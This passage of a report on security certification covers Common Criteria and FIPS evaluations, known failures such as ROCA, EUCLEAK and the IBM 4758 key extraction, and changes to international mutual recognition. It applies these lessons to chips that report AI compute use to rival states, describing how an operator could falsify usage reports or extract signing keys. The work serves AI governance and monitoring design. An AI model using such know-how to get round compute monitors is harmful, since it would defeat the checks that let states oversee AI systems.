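Even a strict laboratory that works for the right client checks a product only against written requirements. If those requirements leave out the attacks that customers face, a product can pass an honest evaluation and still be easy to break into. This can happen in four ways. The requirements may assume a safer environment than the customer has. The vendor may leave weak functions out of the evaluation. A certified component may become insecure when combined with uncertified software. And the companies that have to meet the requirements may help write them and keep them undemanding.

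### Windows among friends

In October 2002 the American scheme, NIAP, certified Microsoft's Windows 2000 operating system at EAL4, with an added requirement for fixing flaws. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the system also met NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). That profile was meant for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidental or casual breaches. NSA stated that it was not meant to protect against determined attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers.

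The profile lists no threats. NSA derived the requirements from three policies: only authorised people may use the system, they may see only what they need, and they are accountable for what they do. It also assumed that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, and that every other computer the system communicates with is under the same management and follows the same rules.

That last assumption excludes ordinary use of the internet, because an office computer that opens a web page is communicating with a machine someone else manages. Most Windows customers in 2002 probably did this every day, and the certificate did not cover it.

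An evaluation needs some assumptions, because no operating system can protect files from an administrator who gives them away. But each assumption moves a task from the product to the customer. The laboratory does not check whether customers can do that task, and it does not test the attacks that the assumption rules out.

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro translated the profile into advice for customers: don't connect the system to the internet, don't run email, and don't install software unless you fully trust its developer. He argued that the high assurance level added little because it only made customers surer that Windows met inadequate requirements.

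Shapiro went too far when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. SAIC, the laboratory that evaluated Windows, ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations and added its own tests where it found gaps. NIAP also expected that ordinary users might try to get around the controls, so the certificate was some evidence that Windows kept one employee out of another's files. Shapiro conceded that the profile was the most complete then available for operating systems.

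Microsoft (2002) called the certificate a milestone and praised the laboratory's "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level". The testing, however deep, did not cover the attackers whom NSA had excluded. Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and Windows Vista Enterprise later earned certificates under the same profile, according to Microsoft Press' *Microsoft Windows Security*.

A newer operating-system profile from NIAP is more realistic. It covers attackers on the network and malicious programs that act in a user's name, but still assumes that the administrator is not hostile and the hardware is trustworthy.

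### Functions outside the evaluation

GAO found that a vendor could drop a flawed function from its evaluation. The vendor then had to fix only the flaws in the functions that remained.

Suppose a laboratory finds a flaw in a firewall's remote administration, and the fix would take three months. The vendor deletes remote administration from the security target and gets its certificate on time. The firewall still ships with the function, and customers may well switch it on. A careful reader of the security target could see that the evaluation did not cover remote administration, but could not tell that the laboratory had found a flaw in it.

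Nobody knows how often vendors did this. NIAP officials told GAO that nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors made it hard to collect data on flaws and fixes. A narrow evaluation can also be sensible, because GAO found that vendors tended to include functions that agencies did not need, which raised the cost.

A profile can have the same gap. The network-device profile from ND iTC applies to intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of an attack. The laboratory checks how such a device handles logins, updates, logs and encrypted connections, but under this profile alone, the device can earn a certificate without anyone testing whether it detects intrusions. ND iTC calls the requirements a baseline and leaves special functions to further documents, such as the firewall module. But a buyer who sees only that the device has a certificate could easily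 assume that its intrusion detection was tested too.

### Uncertified software on the IBM 4758

Banks keep their most valuable cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers that use the keys without revealing them. One of these, the IBM 4758, was certified at level 4 of FIPS 140, the highest level. According to Murdoch and colleagues, anyone trying to open it would have had to get through layers of tamper-detecting mesh and hard resin without setting off temperature sensors or X-ray detectors.

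The evaluation covered the hardware and the core software, but not IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture, the banking software that ran on top. This software controlled what the bank's staff could do with the keys, and one of its main tasks was to stop any single person from obtaining the most sensitive ones.

In 2001 Mike Bond, one of the paper's authors, showed that the software failed at this task. It still supported older, weaker encryption, and its rules let an attacker use the weak keys to undermine the strong ones. A single insider could extract the keys without opening the case, so the tamper protection didn't protect them even though it still worked.

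An evaluation of the banking software might also have missed the flaw, since Murdoch and colleagues call the attack subtle, but nobody had asked the evaluators to examine that software. The Ware Report warned in 1970 that tests might be unable to show that the boundary between certified and uncertified parts would hold. Murdoch and colleagues found in 2012 that there was still no general technique for judging a system whose parts deserve different degrees of trust.

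An AI chip could fail in the same way. Suppose a certified component guards the signing key while uncertified firmware counts the chip's workload. If the firmware counts wrongly, the component will sign a false report, and the signature will still be valid.

### Vendors at the drafting table

Vendors have long wanted to help write the requirements. In 2007 Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the software company Symantec, told Route Fifty that vendors should have "a seat at the table". The printer maker Lexmark was already helping NIAP with a profile for printers. Cisco's *Common Criteria* (2011), a discussion paper calling for reform, proposed that vendors, laboratories and governments write profiles together, with equal weight for each participant.

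Suppose five firewall vendors and a government agency are deciding whether a security profile should require firewalls to withstand a certain attack. Two of the vendors would have to redesign their products to meet the requirement or lose government sales, so they argue that it is premature. A group that works by consensus will probably make it optional. All five products can then earn the certificate, and a buyer who looks only at the profile's name cannot tell which ones resist the attack.

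There is little public evidence that vendors have weakened a particular requirement this way. Drafting histories rarely show who argued for what. The ESM Technical Community's *Standard Protection Profile for Enterprise Security Management Access Control* (2012) has one of the more informative histories. The community finished its first complete draft in October 2011, and over the next four months the text changed to address NIAP's concerns before its public release. The government was therefore checking a draft that the community had already written.

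Keeping vendors out of writing profiles also causes problems. Cisco complained that profiles written mainly by governments contained requirements incompatible with vendors' products and processes. If no product can meet a profile, buyers get no certified products. Governments don't always write strict requirements either, since the NSA issued the profile that Windows met.

### Collaborative profiles

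The United States now requires vendors to meet the profile for their type of product. In 2013, NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels, according to *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing*, a page by the equipment vendor Black Box. According to NSA (2023), a product must pass evaluation against "technology-specific security requirements" before agencies may buy it for national security systems.

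The Recognition Arrangement moved in the same direction with collaborative protection profiles. An international technical community writes each one, and several national schemes approve it. Since 2014 the arrangement has recognised only evaluations against these profiles and evaluations up to EAL2. The technical community for network devices, ND iTC, published its first profile in February 2015 and version 4.0 in November 2025.

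That profile requires what the standard calls exact conformance. The vendor must include every mandatory requirement in its security target and may add only the optional ones that the profile lists. A companion document specifies what the evaluator must do for each requirement.

The tests can be very specific. In one test from NIAP's operating-system profile, the evaluator uses a trusted program to generate ten pairs of cryptographic keys, makes five invalid, and gives all ten to the product. The product should accept the five valid pairs and reject the others. Any competent laboratory testing the same product this way should get the same result.

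Cisco considered this kind of repeatability essential for states to accept each other's certificates. In its view, security targets had let vendors set very specific limits on what laboratories evaluated, which confused customers and eroded mutual recognition. Black Box adds that profiles make products easier to compare. Both companies sell equipment to governments and gain from simpler rules, but the argument is convincing. If a laboratory finds a flaw in a mandatory function, the vendor can no longer drop that function from the evaluation. Fixed tests also give lenient laboratories less discretion.

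Rasma Mozuraite Araby, a lead evaluator at the laboratory atsec, argued against the plan in atsec's *The Price to Pay* (2012). Collaborative profiles would normally stop at the depth of EAL2. They could go up to EAL4 only if the technical community showed that different national schemes could repeat the extra work. The certificate could not cover additional functions or deeper checks, so a government that wanted either would have to pay for a separate evaluation that other states would not have to accept.

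New kinds of product would have no profile. Araby quoted Yi Mao's remark that this would not be the vendor's fault but "a consequence of their own innovation". atsec sells evaluations and stood to lose work if they became shallower, but the limits Araby listed came from the official plan.

Another objection is that laboratories may simply work through a checklist. Higaki told Route Fifty in 2007 that nothing in a protection profile assured customers that a vendor had kept vulnerabilities out of its software. In the same article, Alan Paller complained that laboratories tested the paperwork and not the product. The new tests partly address Paller's complaint, because evaluators run them on the product itself, but they do not resolve Higaki's concern. The test with ten key pairs shows that the product recognises a bad key, but a serious error could lie in code that no listed test reaches. sec-certs'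 *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems Version 4.3* lists NIAP's profile at EAL1, the lowest assurance level.

Tests with fixed steps are the easiest to repeat, but an attacker does not have to follow those steps. The reform was probably a good tradeoff for ordinary office equipment, because most buyers could not compare security targets and now get a known minimum. Equipment that has to withstand a hostile government needs both the common tests and skilled people who are free to attack it however they like. The results of those attacks will differ between laboratories, so rival states will find it harder to agree on them.

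### Design, installation and recertification

Even a demanding profile covers only part of what makes a working system secure. The Ware Report proposed three kinds of certification, which Murdoch and colleagues quote at length:

- Design certification establishes that the safeguards in the hardware and software work as intended and are sufficient together. Later copies of the design need only a check that the safeguards are present and working.
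- Installation certification establishes that the safeguards are present and working in the equipment on site, including its communication links. It also examines the procedures and the organisation of the people who control the equipment.
- Recertification repeats some of this work periodically, as circumstances require.

Murdoch and colleagues classify the Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria as design certification. The genugate certificate fits this description because it does not cover any particular installation of the firewall. The yearly reassessment that BSI recommends comes closer to recertification, but it is optional.

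Other bodies fill some of the gap. GAO explains that American agencies must put the whole system through a separate accreditation after they buy a certified product. Visa and MasterCard run schemes that include some installation checks, though they keep the results secret. Recertification is weaker, because the certificates for card terminals usually expire only after the vendor has stopped selling the model. Murdoch and colleagues suggest also requiring a new evaluation whenever criminals become more capable.

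A relying state cannot inspect a rival's data centre the way an agency inspects its own system. It would therefore need installation certification more than most buyers do, to check that the chips in the racks match the certified design and that nobody has rewired or replaced them. It would also need recertification, because the owner has years to tamper with the chips.

### Six lines for an AI chip

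Suppose that states want a profile for an AI chip that reports its own use. A very short draft might read:

1. Asset: the accuracy and completeness of the chip's reports on how much computing it has done.
2. Threat: someone with physical access alters the chip or its firmware so that it reports too little.
3. Threat: someone extracts the signing key and uses it to sign false reports.
4. Assumption: the operator may be hostile, keeps the chips for years and can destroy some of them to learn how they work.
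5. Requirement: the chip signs and numbers every report, and stops computing if it detects tampering.
6. Test: the laboratory plays the part of anyone the assumption allows to be hostile, and tries to falsify the reports with attacks of high potential.

If only the fourth line changes, to "the operator is trusted, follows the manual and keeps the chips in a locked building", the profile still lists both threats, but almost nobody is left to carry them out. Outsiders cannot reach the chips, and the profile now assumes that the people who can are honest. The chip must still detect tampering, but a cheap sensor is enough because the laboratory no longer has a reason to attack it as a dishonest operator would. The evaluators spend their time on network attacks instead.

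A chip could pass this evaluation even if any technician in the building could read out its signing key. The certificate would still refer to accurate reports and high attack potential. It would give the relying state some assurance that strangers could not falsify the reports, but none about the operator, who has the strongest motive to do so.

This wording could easily enter a real profile. ND iTC assumes that a network device's surroundings keep it physically secure and that administrators follow all the guidance. It also does not require a device that runs as software on a shared computer to withstand a malicious administrator of that computer. These assumptions are reasonable for a router that protects its owner, but a group that used the document as a template for AI chips might copy them too.

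Exact conformance would then make the mistake hard to correct. A vendor that had built strong protection against its own customers could not add that protection to the security target, so the laboratory would not evaluate it. The relying state would therefore have to get the fourth line right while the profile was still a draft.

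## How secure have certified products turned out to be?

Even a profile with the right assumptions is of little use if laboratories miss the flaws they are supposed to look for. To find out how often they do, a government could compare the number of flaws discovered in certified products with the number in similar products that nobody evaluated. No certification scheme appears to have published such a comparison.

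The American scheme could have collected part of the data, despite the laboratories' non-disclosure agreements. GAO suggested publishing totals that would not expose any vendor's secrets. In 2007 the Defense Department replied that NIAP's staff had a tight budget and had instead worked on redesigning their oversight and charging vendors fees. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

The totals would not have shown how secure certified products are anyway. The two or three fixes that officials reported for an average evaluation could have removed nearly all of a product's flaws, or only a few out of fifty.

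### Matching certificates to known flaws

Outside researchers have since tried to measure the security of certified products from public documents. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that downloads the records of all certified products from the Common Criteria portal, which at the time covered 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. The tool compares these records with the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of known flaws.

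Each entry in the catalogue lists the affected products by vendor, name and version. The tool records a match if the vendor is the same, the main version numbers agree and the product's name is close enough to the title on the certificate. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates by hand and found that 89 percent were correct. Nobody knows how many real matches the tool missed, and many flaws never enter the catalogue, so the researchers treat their counts as a lower bound.

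They linked 362 certificates, about 7 percent, to at least one known vulnerability. The other 93 percent were not necessarily secure, because the tool could find only 684 of the certified products in the catalogue's product listings. More than half of those 684 had a known vulnerability. That share probably overestimates the rate among all certified products, because many products enter the listings only when someone reports a flaw in them. The tool also counts flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory never examined.

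About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification. The rest were already public, and the vendor may have patched some of them in the certified version, but the documents seldom make this clear. The types of mistake were much the same as in open-source software. The most common was the buffer overflow, where a program writes past the memory reserved for it.

The researchers also tested whether products that were evaluated more deeply tended to have fewer or milder flaws. They left out smart cards, because the catalogue has hardly any entries for them. For the other products, they compared the assurance level and nine separate requirements with the number of vulnerabilities disclosed while the certificate was valid, and with their average severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the main rank correlations, which can range from −1 to 1.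 A negative value means that products with stricter requirements tended to have fewer or milder flaws. Brackets mark values that were not significant in the researchers' test for a negative correlation.

| Requirement | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | (−0.02) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Developer's control of versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
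| Test coverage | (−0.03) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of the product's interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | (0.06) | (0.14) |

Products with stricter evaluations had almost as many known vulnerabilities as other products, but those vulnerabilities tended to be less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the link with severity strong, but this overstates it, because even a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the rankings.

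### Correlation and cause

The link between higher assurance levels and less severe flaws could arise even if evaluation did nothing to improve products. For example, there might be 100 simple products whose flaws have an average severity of 5 and 100 complex ones whose flaws average 8. Because simple products are cheaper to evaluate in depth, 80 of them might be certified at EAL4, compared with 20 of the complex ones, and the rest at EAL2. The average severity would then be 5.6 at EAL4 and 7.4 at EAL2.

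Careful vendors may also be more willing to pay for a deep evaluation. One of the strongest correlations in the table is with how well the developer tracks versions and changes. Good records don't remove severe flaws by themselves, but a company that keeps them probably writes better software too. Evaluation may have taught some vendors these habits, as several told GAO, in which case part of the correlation would reflect a real benefit of evaluation.

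The numbers are also skewed because researchers look harder at popular products. A vendor with good procedures for fixing flaws probably publishes more of them too, which may be why the last row of the table has positive values. The numbers could also hide a benefit of deep evaluation if buyers demand it mainly for products that attackers find attractive, since more people will look for flaws in those products. An experiment like the one in Gujarat, with evaluation depth assigned at random, could separate these effects, but nobody seems to have run one.

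### Flaws in shared components

Certified products often contain other certified products. A smart card may combine a chip, a cryptographic library, an operating system and an application, with separate certificates for several of these layers. The laboratory that evaluates the finished card normally checks only that the card uses the certified chip in the way the chip's documentation prescribes. Not examining the chip again saves money, but it means that a flaw in the chip can end up in every card that uses it.

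*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) mapped these connections among 5,394 certified products. It found that 62 percent of smart cards shared components or evaluation results with another certified product, compared with under 3 percent of products unrelated to smart cards. In November 2023, the ten products that others relied on most were all chips, and 23 percent of the smart cards with valid certificates depended on them.

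To estimate how far a flaw might spread, the researchers read the references to the most widely used product in each of 15 groups of connected products. In 69 percent of the 245 references, the other product contained the whole of the widely used one. The researchers left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand.

The extended study, *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (Janovský, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025), covered almost 6,000 certificates and found that at least a tenth of all certified products still relied on a dozen components. A presentation by two members of the team, *sec-certs* (Matyas and Svenda, 2026), gave a lower share for smart cards, with the top ten products used in 16 percent of active ones.

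### ROCA

In the 2024 study, 77 certified products relied directly or indirectly on a chip from the German manufacturer Infineon, more than on any other component. BSI had certified the chip in 2012. It came with a software library for generating RSA keys, which many devices use for encryption and digital signatures. The library had a flaw, now known as ROCA, that made many of the keys it generated insecure.

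ROCA became public in 2017, after outside researchers, including Matyas and Svenda, found it. By then, chips with the flawed library had been certified for about five years. Matyas and Svenda put the number of affected devices at more than a billion.

Estonia's national identity card was among them. France had certified the card's platform in 2013. In June 2017 a warning from an Austrian company went to all EU member states, but it named only two certified products and the firm that had assembled them, not Infineon. Estonia's card used a different certified chip with the same library, and the government did not realise that the warning applied to the card. The government found out in early September, shortly before local elections in which citizens could use the card to vote online.

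Janovsky and colleagues later showed that the connection was in the public certification documents, but only an expert who searched for the exact version of the library would have found it. Their tool links 16 certificates directly to ROCA and finds 119 more that refer to those 16. Some of the 119 products may never have used the flawed function.

### EUCLEAK

Roche (2024), of the small security company NinjaLab, disclosed a second flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library in *EUCLEAK*, this time in the code for another common type of digital signature. Someone who had an affected device for a few minutes could extract its secret key and copy the device. The affected products include the YubiKey 5, a popular security key for logging in to websites.

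Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for 14 years and gone through about 80 evaluations. He lists 77 certification reports on 19 chip models and 27 reports on smaller updates. The evaluations were demanding. Most of the chips required the same depth of vulnerability analysis that genua added for its firewall. The required depth was one step lower for the trusted platform modules (TPMs), which protect keys inside computers.

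The figure of 80 is partly inferred. Roche carried out the full attack on two products and found strong signs of the same flaw in two newer ones. He concluded from this that all Infineon security chips with the company's library were vulnerable. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this, but it wrote a patch.

### Eighty misses in a row

If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them would miss it would be 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7 percent. So either the chance of detection was much lower than 5 percent, or the misses were not independent.

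If each evaluation had only a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw, all 80 would miss it about 45 percent of the time. The misses were probably also related, because laboratories reuse earlier results when a chip changes little, and they try similar attacks. If the 80 evaluations amounted to only eight separate attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, all eight would fail about 66 percent of the time.

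Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the calculation he targeted. A laboratory that tried only known attacks would therefore have missed the flaw however often it tested. An evaluator may also have noticed something odd and judged it harmless, which outsiders can't rule out because the detailed reports are confidential.

Money was probably not the main obstacle, since Roche's basic equipment cost about €10,000. He also used a €30,000 oscilloscope, but was confident that the cheaper one in his basic setup would have been enough. He lacked the source code that the laboratories had, but he had more time. The project took two years with long breaks, including one after he had given up on it, and a laboratory with a fixed price and a deadline can rarely work that way.

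EUCLEAK is also an unusual case, since we know about it only because every laboratory missed it. If Infineon's library had once contained 60 flaws of this kind, each with a 1.7 percent chance of surviving all 80 evaluations, we should expect about one to survive. The laboratories would have caught the other 59, and the public would never have heard of them. One surviving flaw is therefore weak evidence of how good the laboratories are on average.

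It does suggest that repeated evaluations by similar laboratories add less than their number implies. A relying state would probably gain more from one laboratory that starts from scratch with its own methods than from many that build on each other's results.

### What happened to the certificates

Roche informed Infineon, BSI and ANSSI in April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch by late July. After he published the flaw in September, BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs with updated software, according to *EUCLEAK*, an article on the German technology news site heise online. The site did not report that BSI had withdrawn any old certificates. BSI told it that manufacturers inform their own customers about possible updates. In another heise online article, *Yubikey cloning attack*, BSI said that official German documents do not combine an Infineon chip with Infineon's library.

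The new certificates do not make most devices already in use more secure. According to Roche, the library on these chips usually cannot be updated after sale, so the devices will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them. Yubico, for example, switched new YubiKey 5 keys to its own library in May 2024, but owners of older keys cannot install it.

It is harder to trace what happened to the certificates after ROCA. BSI kept certifying one of the chip models that had come with the flawed library. Roche's list shows five certificates for it between 2012 and 2020, though a later one may cover a corrected library. The Common Criteria portal does not list the reason a certificate ended early, so an outsider cannot tell which ended because of ROCA.

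Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year instead of the usual five. Only two matched a known vulnerability, so the researchers think vendors usually end certificates early for other reasons.

France's ANSSI takes a clearer position, listing only products whose certificates have not expired or been invalidated by a known vulnerability. But when a product disappears from the list, readers still cannot tell whether its certificate expired or a flaw invalidated it.

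Withdrawing a certificate does not always lead to a fresh examination of the product. Janovsky and colleagues (2024) found that a scheme had archived four certificates together after a vulnerability was discovered, then quickly issued new ones by reusing the old evaluation results. They also saw vendors respond to a flaw by narrowing what the certificate covered instead of fixing the product.

Certificates for updated products can be just as unhelpful. The first study examined 25 updates that vendors had made after a vulnerability became public. One left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another, made three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the target of evaluation, but their reasoning was in a confidential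 report. A relying state would need to see that reasoning to judge whether the devices in a rival's data centre were still safe to rely on.

### Why security chips have done better

Despite ROCA and EUCLEAK, security chips are probably the most successful area of Common Criteria certification. They have to protect their secrets even when an attacker holds the device, and breaking one usually takes skill, equipment and physical access, though ROCA did not require access to the device. After publishing EUCLEAK, NinjaLab advised people to keep using their YubiKeys because the keys protect against fake login pages, a far more common danger.

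The vulnerability catalogue doesn't show how much more secure these chips are. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct smart-card flaws in it, affecting 23 certificates, but the catalogue is not the industry's main way of reporting vulnerabilities. The case for smart-card certification therefore depends more on how it works than on a count of flaws.

The chips are simple compared with an operating system. They store keys, sign data and do little else, so evaluators have less to examine. Their requirements also assume a capable attacker. Many follow the same protection profile, which its sponsors, Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, revised in 2026, according to the digital security industry association Eurosmart (2026). So vendors can support demanding requirements for their own products, at least when customers such as banks and passport authorities want them.

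Laboratories in this area also share what they learn. In Europe, they meet with chip makers and certification bodies in a working group that maintains a common list of attack methods and agrees how to rate their difficulty. When someone discovers a new attack, other laboratories can add it to their tests, which makes it harder for a vendor to find a laboratory that doesn't know about it. Sharing helps much less against attacks that nobody in the group has thought of, and it may make all the laboratories miss the same flaws.

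Regular re-evaluation gives laboratories a chance to apply new methods. When a product is built from certified parts, Germany and the Netherlands require its oldest certificate to be reassessed every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that about 1 percent of such Dutch products and 23 percent of German ones relied on a certificate that was too old under this rule. The true figures could be lower, because some reassessments may not have been published.

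Public documents help when an evaluation misses a vulnerability. In 2019 researchers found a vulnerability in a certified smart card and used the certification documents to trace the cause to a certified cryptographic library. The library offered two sets of functions, one secure and one fast, and the card's developer had probably used the fast set by mistake. The library's security target already described the difference, and the researchers could not have traced the cause without that document.

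AI control infrastructure could copy much of this, especially if its security functions sit in a small, separate chip. But EUCLEAK is a minor danger to most YubiKey owners because the attack requires physical access, and a data-centre owner who wants to break the chip already has that access.

The deepest part of these evaluations also gets little recognition abroad, as with the genugate. In 2026 BSI certified another Infineon security chip at EAL6 with additions, but the Recognition Arrangement covers only the components up to EAL2.

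## Why have states narrowed, left or replaced mutual recognition?

The member states themselves lowered the limit on mutual recognition of certificates from EAL4 to EAL2 in 2014. Since then Britain and New Zealand have stopped issuing certificates, and the European Union has replaced its members' national schemes with a common one. The Recognition Arrangement gained members over the same years, but they now promise each other less than members did in 2000.

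### The terms of the arrangement

The current version of the arrangement (CCRA) dates from 2014 and has eighteen articles. It keeps the order and most of the rules of CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000). The members are government agencies, and under Article 2 they "plan to recognise" each other's certificates.

That article also limits which evaluations members must recognise. In 2000 it covered everything required for EAL1 to EAL4. It now covers evaluations up to EAL2 and evaluations against a collaborative protection profile, so other members need not recognise the deeper part of the genugate's evaluation.

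Under Article 3, a member may decline a certificate when recognising it would conflict with the member's laws, and in particular when it is considering using the product to protect classified information. It may decline only for that use. A ministry could accept a foreign firewall for its public website and refuse the same firewall for its secret network. Most governments would insist on such an exception, but it means the arrangement need not apply where a flaw would do the most harm. Under the 2000 text, members were expected to cover "some sensitive government systems" through separate agreements. A state that relied on monitors in a rival's AI data centres would probably consider them just as sensitive.

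The relying state's main protection against an incompetent issuer is Article 9, which requires every existing member to consent to a new member or a new certification body. Other members also observe how a new body handles an actual certification before they recognise its work. There are fewer checks after that. Under Article 6, other members reassess each body about every five years, and these assessments are described as voluntary. A certification body can change a lot between assessments, as NIAP's loss of validators showed.

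A relying state may also be unable to see the evidence. Members share information under Article 8, but a laboratory or certification body can disclose a vendor's commercial secrets only if the vendor agrees in writing. The vendor can therefore withhold the detailed evaluation report from a foreign government that doubts the result.

If one member doubts another's certificate for a router, the two negotiate under Article 11 and then go to the Management Committee, on which every member sits, including the issuer. If they still disagree, the doubting state may stop recognising the affected certificates. A relying state needs that power, but it does not include a right to inspect the router or make anyone fix it. The issuing state can also leave the arrangement by written notice under Article 16, and the 2000 text sets no notice period. Under Article 18, members cannot take each other to court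 over the arrangement, and neither a certificate nor its recognition is a warranty.

These terms are weak, but stronger ones might have kept states from joining. Many of the members are security agencies. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA*, Greece's representative is its National Intelligence Service, and Spain's certification body is part of its intelligence centre. Such agencies would be unlikely to accept a legal duty to trust foreign products.

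### From EAL4 to EAL2

According to a NIAP announcement, the American scheme still recognised foreign certificates up to EAL4 in January 2009. The Management Committee agreed on a new direction in Paris on 17 September 2012. Its vision statement, CCRA (2012), presents collaborative profiles as a way to get "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results" and as documents that several governments could use when buying products. Every member supported the profiles, but two, which the statement does not name, objected to limiting recognition to EAL2 for everything else.

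Others acknowledged that earlier results had been hard to compare, though the committee did not. Cisco's discussion paper *Common Criteria Embrace, Reform, Extend* (2011) listed inconsistent results across laboratories among the main criticisms of the standard. Gerald Krummeck, who ran atsec's German laboratory, wrote more bluntly in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that some nations had apparently concluded they could not trust other nations' certificates at the old levels.

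At EAL4 a laboratory studies source code and decides for itself where to look for weaknesses. One laboratory might give the job to a specialist for forty days and another to a generalist for ten, and both certificates would read EAL4. atsec (2013) blamed the members for never specifying the technical competence that schemes and laboratories needed, or setting up proper oversight of them. On this view, the members should have improved the weaker laboratories instead of lowering the level. atsec had a commercial interest, but two governments shared at least part of its objection.

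A reader who commented on Krummeck's post blamed cost and delay instead. Cost and delay probably explain why governments wanted simpler evaluations, but not why they withdrew recognition from deeper ones. A government that found EAL4 too slow could have asked its own suppliers for EAL2 and still accepted a German EAL4 certificate. Distrust would explain the withdrawal, and so would a wish to make vendors use the profiles. The United States could hardly insist on profiles at home while it had promised to accept foreign certificates based on claims the vendor chose. No official document appears to show how much each reason mattered.

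Collaborative profiles were also slow to arrive. In August 2013, almost a year after the Paris meeting, atsec found 119 protection profiles on the official website, none of them collaborative. The members recognised less than before for any product without a collaborative profile.

### Britain, New Zealand and the new members

Britain stopped issuing certificates on 1 October 2019. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that ran the scheme, explains why on its web page *Common Criteria*. It considers that good security requires sound product development, system design, awareness of what is going on and quick responses to threats. Evaluating individual products can help, but its relevance to Britain "is diminishing", and few British buyers or developers wanted certificates. The NCSC concluded that running a national scheme was "no longer an appropriate use of our resources".

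Britain remains in the arrangement. It still recognises other members' certificates as "providing a level of confidence" and helps to write collaborative profiles. A British department can rely on a Canadian certificate when it buys a firewall, but the firewall's vendor can no longer get a certificate in Britain.

The NCSC's explanation is plausible, and other evidence suggests that Britain did not oppose mutual recognition itself. Two weeks after the change, the government closed its consultation, *EU Cyber Security Certification (EU Exit) Call for Views*, in which it proposed to seek recognition with future EU schemes case by case. Each scheme would have to improve British security, meet customer demand, benefit British business and be open and transparent. Still, accepting certificates commits Britain to little, and it did not rely on them for the equipment that worried it most, Huawei's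 products for British telephone networks. The NCSC oversaw a dedicated centre that examined those products.

New Zealand, which had run a joint scheme with Australia, made the same change, effective October 2021. According to the Common Criteria announcement, New Zealand's new status better matches the effort it was putting in. Both countries that made the change seem to have decided that producing certificates was not worth the effort, while accepting other states' certificates takes almost none.

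Other states have joined or taken on more work. Poland and Qatar began issuing certificates in 2023. Slovakia joined in 2019, Belgium and Jordan in 2024, and Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus in 2025. The 13 states that signed in 2000 are all still members. *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)*, from the Indian news site Onmanorama, reported in May 2026 that India had begun a two-year term as chair of the board in charge of the standard's technical development. The article calls the arrangement a treaty, which Article 18 rules out.

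| Date | Issuing states | Accepting states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| January 2019 | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| May 2026 | 18 | 18 | 36 |

All the growth in membership since January 2019 has come from states that accept certificates but do not issue them. This growth shows that many governments find certificates useful for ordinary purchases. It is weaker evidence that they trust each other, because an accepting state needs no laboratory of its own and can still refuse a certificate for classified uses.

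### Europe's own scheme

European states had long had a second arrangement with stronger commitments. SOG-IS, a group of senior officials for information security, drew up the *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010) for agencies from eight countries. Only states in the EU or the European Free Trade Association could join. Its members "commit themselves" to recognise certificates up to EAL4, whereas the wider arrangement of 2000 said only that members "should".

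Above EAL4, members recognised certificates only for particular kinds of product, and only from certification bodies that had given extra proof of competence. According to BSI, the national bodies of Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands were the only four that qualified for smart cards at the start. These states accepted each other's deep evaluations of the chips in passports and bank cards. This is the best example of mutual recognition for products whose flaws can do real damage, but the group was small and friendly, and its members knew the products well.

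France and Germany later made a narrower agreement for fixed-time certificates, which come from evaluations with a set number of days. In the text ANSSI publishes, the two sides again plan to build trust in each other's technical judgement.

The EU wanted one system for its whole market. Earlier efforts at recognition within the Union had been "only partly successful", according to the preamble to its 2019 Cybersecurity Act (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *TITLE III*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* then set up a European scheme, EUCC, which uses the Common Criteria and takes over many of SOG-IS's procedures. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, national schemes in the EU lost the right to issue new certificates at the start of March 2026, about a week after BSI certified the genugate. Seven of the 18 issuing states in the Recognition Arrangement belong to the EU,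 so this was a bigger change than Britain's.

Unlike the older arrangements, EUCC has legal force. Every EU member must recognise its certificates, although the Cybersecurity Act leaves defence and national security to the member states. The rules also address some problems that researchers found in older certificates. If a vendor narrows what a certificate covers, the certification body must withdraw it and issue a new one. If a certified product may no longer comply, the body can suspend the certificate, and the vendor must tell its customers.

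The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added a requirement that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publish the security target behind each certificate, at least in English. It also classifies repairing an exploitable vulnerability as a major change that requires a new evaluation, so even a quickly patched product will be uncertified for a while.

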